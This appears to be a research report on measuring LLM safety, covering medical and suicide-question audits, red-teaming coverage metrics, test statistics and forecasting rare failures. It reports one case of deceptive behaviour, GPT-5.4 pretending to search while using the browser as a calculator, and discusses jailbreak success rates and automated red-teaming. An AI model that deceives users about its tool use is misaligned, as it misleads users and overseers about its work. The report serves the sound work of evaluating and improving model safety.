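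For the most recent triage study, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) put 150 questions about breathing and lung disease to three chatbots through their ordinary websites in July 2026. Two-thirds of the questions came from the public, and the chatbots could give free-text answers. Lung specialists graded the answers without knowing which chatbot had written them.

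| Chatbot | Acceptable answers, low-risk questions | Acceptable answers, high-risk questions | Under-triage, high-risk questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 96% | 78% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 92% | 68% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 88% | 58% | 22% |

The study asked 50 questions at each level of risk, so ChatGPT's 8% is four answers, and its true rate could plausibly be about 3% to 19%. The drop in quality from low-risk to high-risk questions is more informative because it appeared in all three chatbots. Part of that drop is unavoidable, since an answer to a harmless question has fewer ways to be dangerous. The study also found serious errors on questions about common symptoms such as breathlessness, which is another reason not to look for high-stakes failures only among rare queries.

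Xiao and colleagues also asked every question again about ten days later. ChatGPT's two answers would have led a patient to take the same action 94% of the time, and Grok's 85%. As with AI Overviews, a single retest could turn up a good answer by chance, even if nothing had been fixed.

### Suicide-related questions in apps and underlying models

In 2025, McBain and colleagues tested whether three chatbots distinguish between safe and dangerous questions about suicide. They asked each chatbot 30 questions, 100 times each, and collected 9,000 responses in total. The questions ranged from statistics and requests for support to questions whose answers could help someone harm themselves, and clinicians had rated the danger of answering each. According to the summary in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* (Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues, 2026), all three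 chatbots refused the most dangerous questions, and two of them always answered the safest. For the questions in between, how often they answered did not meaningfully follow the clinicians' ratings. The models are now old, but they again performed better on clear cases than on intermediate ones.

McBain and others used the same questions in 2026 to compare consumer apps with the application programming interfaces (APIs) that outside developers use to build chatbots into their own products. *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 30,000 responses from five companies' models. For the questions rated most dangerous, 4.6% of responses in the apps were direct answers, compared with 24.8% through the APIs. For questions one level down, the rates were 48.4% and 80.1%.

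This suggests that much of the protection is in the app rather than the model. Publicity could be one reason, because parents and journalists see the app, while a game or homework tool built on the same model attracts less notice. But companies also deliberately give outside developers more freedom to set their own safeguards, and a hospital may need answers that would be inappropriate in a public app. The study tested direct access without added instructions or safeguards, so a carefully built outside product would probably fall between the two rates.

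The gap across all five companies came almost entirely from companies other than Google and OpenAI. Google's Gemini gave slightly more direct answers in its app than through direct access. OpenAI's ChatGPT gave fewer in its app overall, but on the six most dangerous questions it answered directly 35 times in the app and once through direct access, out of 600 responses each. OpenAI's protection on those questions therefore can't have depended mainly on the app.

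A good reply to someone who asks for help with suicidal thoughts is direct and includes a crisis line. The Grok app never gave a direct answer to two such requests, although its underlying model answered both directly every time. Some of the app's replies may still have pointed to other resources, since Cantor and colleagues counted replies that only gave a referral as indirect. Even so, a safeguard seems to have kept direct answers from the people it was supposed to protect.

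### A publicised failure that was also common and grave

OpenAI's work on these conversations followed a great deal of bad publicity. Denver7, a Colorado television station, linked its report on the changes to an earlier story about a family that had sued over ChatGPT's role in a boy's death. Axios reported that in September 2025 OpenAI set out a 120-day plan, with advice from more than 90 doctors in 30 countries. On 3 October it updated ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better and direct people towards professional care. It also expanded access to crisis lines and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions.

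Later that month, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Çelebi (2025), in *OpenAI data reveals 0.15% of ChatGPT users express suicidal thoughts*, put the number of weekly users at more than 800 million by then. At those rates, at least 1.2 million people a week show signs of suicidal planning or intent and at least 560,000 show possible signs of psychosis or mania, although the groups overlap and OpenAI warns that its estimates may change considerably.

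These figures count against a simple form of the claim, that publicity draws developers away from the most harmful failures. This failure was highly visible, but it could also affect more than a million people a week, and the possible harm was death. A company that ranked its repairs by frequency and stakes would have put it near the top even without press coverage. The case therefore can't show whether OpenAI was responding to publicity or to expected harm.

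The repair seems to have worked, although some of OpenAI's scores probably exaggerate the improvement. On a test of conversations about psychosis, mania and delusions, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 93%, according to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). OpenAI had built that test from cases its existing models handled badly, so almost any different model would have scored higher. The score on an older test about suicidal intent rose from 87% to 93%. Clinicians who compared the new model with GPT-4o found 52% fewer undesirable answers on suicide and self-harm and 39% fewer on severe mental illness. They agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time, which suggests that the right answer was often debatable.

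Scores also rose on tests for harassment, the sexual exploitation of people and advice on non-violent crime, although OpenAI may have made other changes in the same update that explain these gains. On SimpleQA, without search, the share of correct answers fell from 46% to 44% and the hallucination rate rose from 49% to 52%. These changes are small, but they don't suggest that a large effort on crisis conversations also made the model more reliable on obscure facts.

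OpenAI kept working on the problem after the first wave of coverage. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes short safety notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. The notes address a subtler failure, in which each request looks harmless and the danger is clear only from earlier messages. In OpenAI's own tests across several conversations, safe responses in suicide and self-harm cases improved by 39%, and users showed no meaningful preference between ordinary chats with and without the notes. No outside audit has yet tested whether the improvement holds for forms of distress that OpenAI's test writers did not anticipate.

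## Coverage measures: what a set of tests says about untested queries

Even a large audit includes only a tiny fraction of the queries users ask, so its usefulness depends on what we can infer from it about the rest. Researchers use "coverage" to mean the share of possible queries, harms or failure types that a set of tests reaches. Nobody can list every possible query, so each measure of coverage counts something easier to count. A set of tests can do well on all of these measures without including a single question about two uncommon drugs.

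### Counting categories of harm

The simplest measure starts from a list of harms, which the developer usually draws up, and counts the categories in which testers found a failure:

coverage = categories with at least one failure found / all categories

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*, used this measure with six categories, including data leaks and misuse of tools. Their automated tester found 47 vulnerabilities in an open OpenAI model, while human experts with the same budget found 12. The tester found vulnerabilities in all six categories, so its coverage was 100%. It would also have scored 100% if it had found 42 vulnerabilities in one category and one in each of the others.

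A set of tests can easily get a high coverage score when the categories are broad. If one category is "dangerous medical advice", a single bad answer about fasting counts as covering all of medicine.

*Jailbreak-Zero* (Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter standard. It counts each of 14 categories separately in each of eight languages, which makes 112 combinations. A combination counts as covered only if more than 1,000 of 10,000 generated prompts produce unsafe answers, after near-duplicates are removed. A tester that passes this threshold in 84 of the 112 combinations has 75% coverage. The threshold keeps a single lucky success from counting as coverage, but it also hides less frequent failures, because a combination with 900 successful prompts scores zero, just like one with none.

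Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues point out that a higher coverage score can mean a better tester or a less safe model. Suppose a company's coverage rises from 50% to 75% in a year when it hired new red teamers and released a new model. To find out which change was responsible, it would have to run the old tests on the new model, or the new tests on the old one.

Comparisons between companies are harder still. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published attack success rates often measure different things under the same name. One team may try each prompt once, while another tries it many times and keeps the worst answer. If each try has a 1% chance of getting a harmful answer, the first team should expect a success rate of 1%, while the second, with 50 independent tries per prompt, should expect about 39% on the same model.

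### Counting clusters of failures

Testers can avoid a fixed list by grouping the failures themselves. The *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026*, which Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini (2026) describe, did this with assistants that answer drivers' questions from a car manual, including one supplied by BMW. Four automated tools searched for questions to which the assistant gave an answer that left out a relevant safety warning. The organisers pooled the failures from all the tools, sorted them into clusters of similar questions, and calculated:

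coverage = clusters in which this tool found a failure / clusters in which any tool found one

If the tools together find 20 clusters of failures and one tool finds 15 of them, that tool's measured coverage is 75%. But if there are another 80 clusters that no tool found, its true coverage is 15%. The denominator includes only known failures, so failures that every tool misses don't lower any tool's score.

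The competition rules guaranteed some shared weaknesses. Questions had to be shorter than 25 words and use only words from an English spelling dictionary. The dictionary rule excluded drivers who misspell something or ask in Turkish. A simple baseline, which had a language model write questions about randomly chosen warnings, reached an average of about 85% of the clusters across the eight setups. The best tool in the competition reached 83%. This is a good reason to compare a coverage score with what random testing would have achieved.

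The tool that found the most failures (898) ranked last overall and did worse than the baseline. It covered fewer clusters and fewer distinct warnings than the winner. The ranking therefore rewarded breadth, but it weighted every warning equally, whether missing it was likely to scratch a door or injure a child.

### Variety and realism

A tester could cover a category with a thousand versions of one trick. To detect this, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues take up to 1,000 successful prompts for each combination of category and language, group them by topic, and average the number of topics:

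diversity = total number of topics across all combinations / number of combinations

If one combination contains 40 topics and another contains 10, diversity is the average, 25, which hides how few topics the second one covers. A large number of topics also doesn't guarantee that the important ones are included. For example, 40 topics in medicine might include vitamins and hangover cures but no drug interactions.

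They also measure fidelity, or how closely the test prompts resemble what users really type. This relies on perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a language model is choosing between at each step. Text that the model finds predictable has low perplexity. They trained a small model on real users' prompts, then compared its perplexity on those prompts with its perplexity on the test prompts:

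fidelity = average over categories of (perplexity of real prompts / perplexity of test prompts)

If real prompts have a perplexity of 20 and the test prompts, all in one category, have a perplexity of 40, fidelity is 0.5. The measure penalises gibberish that no user would type, as intended, but it probably also penalises real questions that are unusual, because words such as the name of an uncommon drug are hard to predict. A tester who wanted a high score would do best to ask about common subjects in common wording.

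Coverage, diversity and fidelity conflict when the budget is fixed. A tester can raise coverage by repeating its most effective trick, which reduces diversity, or by using wording that real people wouldn't, which reduces fidelity.

None of these measures takes account of stakes. Wei and colleagues do give each category an importance weight in the total that their tester tries to maximise, but their coverage formula counts all six categories equally. A version that used expected harm would be easy to write down:

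weighted coverage = expected harm in the subjects tested / expected harm in all subjects

Suppose a company has tested nine of ten subjects. Each of the nine accounts for 1 unit of expected harm, and the untested one, drug combinations, accounts for 11. Ordinary coverage is 90%, but coverage weighted by expected harm is 9/20, or 45%. Harm is difficult to estimate, but a rough estimate would still be better than treating every subject as equally dangerous, as the ordinary formula does.

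### What a clean result rules out

Coverage measures count failures testers found. Companies also cite tests in which no failures appeared, and the value of such a result depends heavily on how rare the failure is.

If a model fails on a fraction p of queries, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this chance for several widely used test sets, including AdvBench, which has 520 harmful requests. A model that fails on one in 1,000 queries has a 59.4% chance of passing all 520. The table gives the chance for other failure rates and numbers of prompts.

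| True failure rate | 250 prompts | 520 prompts | 2,100 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 8.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 77.9% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 97.5% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% |

The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate. Setting (1 − p)⁵²⁰ equal to 5% and solving for p gives 0.57%, or about one query in 174. If the true rate were any higher, 520 tests without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. The rule of three, a shortcut that the statisticians Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in 1983, puts the upper limit at about 3/n after n tests without a failure. Here, 3/520 is 0.58%.

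Kaur uses this arithmetic to defend benchmarks as well as to criticise them. If the concern is a failure rate of 1 in 100, 299 clean results are enough to bring the chance of wrongly passing the model below 5%. A rate of 1 in 1,000 requires 2,995 clean results, and none of the eight test sets Kaur examined is that large.

The limit also applies only to the mixture of queries in the test. If five of the 520 prompts are about drug combinations, five good answers are by themselves consistent with a failure rate of up to 45% on that subject. A company could truthfully report an overall limit of 0.57% while knowing almost nothing about the failure rate on questions where a bad answer is most likely to kill somebody.

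Kaur does account for stakes when calculating how much evidence a decision requires. Suppose a model is equally likely to have a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000, and releasing it with the higher rate would be 100 times as bad as delaying it unnecessarily. The company would then need about 9,204 clean results to justify release. If both rates were ten times lower, it would need about 92,097. This is a sensible way to set the size of a test, but it doesn't help the company choose what to ask.

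Using skilled testers is another way to get better evidence, besides adding prompts. If a tester would break a dangerous model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time, then failing to break a model would lower the chance that it is dangerous from 50% to 10%. Kaur estimates that an ordinary benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence about a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. The 90% and 10% are invented, and a company would have to measure the real figures by having testers try models that it knew to be dangerous or acceptable. Kaur finds that developers often build suitable dangerous models but hardly ever report how often their testers catch them. For the drug question, a pharmacist who knows which combinations cause problems might provide as much evidence as thousands of generated prompts.

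A tester's whole attempt counts as one trial in this calculation, even if it includes a hundred messages, because messages that are each based on the previous reply are not independent tests.

### Similar prompts and real queries

Benchmark prompts are often not independent either, because their writers produce many of them from a few templates. A model that handles one version of a question will probably handle the next, so the second result adds less information. Statisticians adjust for this with the design effect:

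effective number of prompts = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family of similar ones, and ρ measures how strongly their results go together, from 0 if they are unrelated to 1 if the whole family always passes or fails as one. With 520 prompts in families of ten and a ρ of just 0.1, the effective number is 520/1.9, or about 274. The rule of three then gives an upper limit of roughly 1.1% instead of 0.57%. If ρ were 1, there would in effect be only 52 tests, and the limit would be 5.6%. (Kaur warns that putting the effective number into such formulas gives only an approximation.)

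Testers still need variants to judge a repair, but 20 wordings of one question about liver tests are mostly evidence about liver tests.

A larger problem is that the prompts may not resemble what users ask. Kaur compared AdvBench and another popular set, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Whether compared by wording or by meaning, the benchmark prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.19 to one another and below 0.06 to the real queries. By a different measure, the two benchmarks were about as far from each other as from the real queries, so using both still doesn't provide a sample of ordinary use.

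The comparison has limits, most of which Kaur acknowledges. The benchmarks are meant to imitate attackers, and comparing them with ordinary queries can't show how well they do that. Some of the gap is also inevitable, because real queries differ greatly from one another too. The collection doesn't perfectly represent ordinary use either, since it contains an unusual number of conversations in which people were testing what a model could or would do, as Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) found in *Clio*.

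Whatever the distance between two sets of queries, a clean result on one puts no limit on failures in the other unless there is some reason to think the model treats them alike. For example, good answers to 520 requests for help with crimes are no evidence that the model will answer questions about eviction deadlines correctly.

### How many kinds of failure remain

Testers can use the failures they find to gauge what they have missed. One way is the Good-Turing estimate, which gave the share of unseen birthdays in the theory of hallucination. Suppose a red team records 500 failures and sorts them into types, 120 of which appear only once. The chance that the next failure will be of a new type is about 120/500, or 24%. If only five types had appeared once, the chance would be about 1%, and the team could reasonably conclude that continuing with its current approach would reveal little more.

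That conclusion would apply only to the team's current way of testing. A team that writes all its prompts in English could bring the estimate down to 1% without learning anything about failures in Amharic. The estimate also depends on the team searching the same way throughout. It will be too high if testers move on as soon as they find a new type, since most types will then appear only once, and too low if they go back to a trick that works.

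The result also depends on how broadly a team defines a type. A team that files every wrong dose under "medical error" will soon stop finding new types, while one that files each drug separately may never stop. Every type also counts equally, so the 24% could consist of fatal errors or trivial ones.

### Starting from what people ask

Developers can avoid unrepresentative prompts by starting with real conversations. Anthropic's tool for this, originally called Clio and now Anthropic Insights, has a language model summarise each conversation in a sample, leaving out private details. It then groups similar summaries, has a model describe each group, and arranges the groups into a hierarchy that staff can browse. When Tamkin and colleagues tested it on 19,476 artificial conversations with known subjects, it categorised 94% correctly. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

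The tool can reveal faults that nobody had thought to test for. Tamkin and colleagues compared how worrying each group of conversations looked with how often Anthropic's safety filters flagged it. Without relying on complaints, they found that the filters were wrongly flagging people who wanted help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players who listed their monsters' combat statistics, and were missing translations of sexually explicit text.

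Rare queries are another matter. Tamkin and colleagues write that the tool is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns". It looks for themes across many conversations, and in research studies it discards any group with too few conversations or users, to protect privacy. If the minimum were 50 conversations in a sample of 250,000, a subject would vanish if it came up less than once in 5,000 conversations. (Anthropic drops this minimum when it investigates abuse, but it still looks for patterns rather than single cases.)

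Staff can count a rare type of request if they already know to look for it. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports an analysis of 250,000 conversations from one week. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01% of American conversations, and requests that broke Anthropic's election rules made up about 0.002%. Even if the whole sample was American, that would be only about 25 and 5 conversations, respectively. A company could count questions about drug combinations in the same way, but only if someone had thought to look for them.

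The privacy rules are likely to get stricter. Researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from data that Anthropic planned to publish, and could not. They did link one group to a popular piece of software, and Anthropic says in its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) that it will raise its minimum group sizes substantially. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, think the risk is greater than that audit implied. By adding their own conversations to their own copy of the system, they recovered the medical history from up to 65% of invented target conversations. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but impractical on its real service. Larger groups protect a patient with an unusual disease by making that patient's questions harder to find.

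Usage data can also measure stakes. This spring, Anthropic let three outside groups design studies of about 250,000 conversations each. Anthropic reports that one group, at Stanford University, found that more than half of conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. Such tasks were most common when people wanted professional guidance, especially on law or money. Claude made these judgements, and Anthropic warns that the results are sensitive to how researchers word a question. The study also didn't check whether the answers were right. Still, it shows that a developer could sort conversations by stakes and test the serious ones more heavily.

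OpenAI has also chosen past conversations to inspect by using models to find those in which the user's mood got worse, according to its alignment blog. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain a violation of the company's rules for model behavior. This method can find problems that no journalist has written about but, like other user feedback, it misses errors that users don't notice.

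### Replaying conversations with a new model

OpenAI also uses real conversations to test models before release, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They draw a random sample of recent conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Other models grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad replies is the forecast, and after release the researchers grade real conversations in the same way to check it. They used about 1.3 million conversations in all, from August 2025 to March 2026.

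They compared these forecasts with ones based on OpenAI's "challenging prompts", taken from real use, that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases where the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least half between models, forecasts from the replayed conversations got the direction of change right 12 times. Forecasts from the challenging prompts were right 7 times, about what chance would produce. This is a small sample, but it is some of the most direct evidence that a collection of known failures is a poor guide to how a new model will behave in general. A company that tested only for known failures could easily miss that its model was getting worse.

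The forecasts were good but uneven. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a typical error of a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be forecast as 15 or 7. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The model was predicted to use the web browser as a calculator while pretending to search in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. Overall, the method did no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It did better when the rate changed a lot, and developers most need to know about those cases.

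For privacy and technical reasons, Williams and colleagues left out business customers, users who had not agreed to share their data, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. These exclusions may matter especially for high-stakes questions, because a person worried about a diagnosis has good reason to use a temporary chat or upload a test result.

The 20 kinds of misbehaviour were either forbidden content, such as sexual material, or misaligned actions, such as deceiving the user about tools. An honest mistake about two drugs doesn't obviously belong to either group. OpenAI says the method could measure any property of a model's replies, but a grader would need to know the right answer to catch such a mistake.

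Outsiders can use a less accurate version of this method. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44, still accurate enough to tell a common problem from a rare one. But WildChat leans towards casual and creative use, so outsiders who rely on it have fewer serious questions to work with.

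### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a day, behaviour at that rate would occur 5,000 times a day.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tries to estimate failures that a small test would miss. A model's answers vary between attempts, so a query that gets a safe answer once may still have a small chance of getting a dangerous one. The researchers estimated that chance for every query in a small sample, fitted a curve to the ten highest estimates, and extended it to predict the highest chance in a much larger set. Engineers do something similar when they use a few decades of river levels to estimate the worst flood in a century.

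When 900 queries were used to predict the worst among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the truth. That margin is wide, since with a forecast of 1 in 1,000 the true value could be anywhere from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. Such a forecast could still warn a developer to expect failures after a test that found none. Across a wider range of settings, the forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

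The method assumes that the small sample and the later queries come from the same source. It can predict what happens when people ask many more questions of the kinds in the sample, but a curve fitted to chemistry questions will not predict errors on eviction questions. The method also depends on automatic grading, which Microsoft's red team found less reliable in medicine.

Williams and colleagues suggest using stratified sampling to deal with rare failures, though they have not yet built it into their method. This means sampling more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting for the oversampling in the final estimate. Weighting the sample by stakes would work the same way. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is about combining drugs, and that the model gets 1% of these dangerously wrong. A random sample of a million messages would contain about 100 such questions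 and, on average, one dangerous answer, with a 37% chance of containing no dangerous answers.

If the company instead picked out 3,000 drug questions from its traffic, it would expect about 30 dangerous answers, enough to estimate the error rate fairly well. A pharmacist would need about 250 hours, or six working weeks, to check all 3,000 answers at five minutes each.
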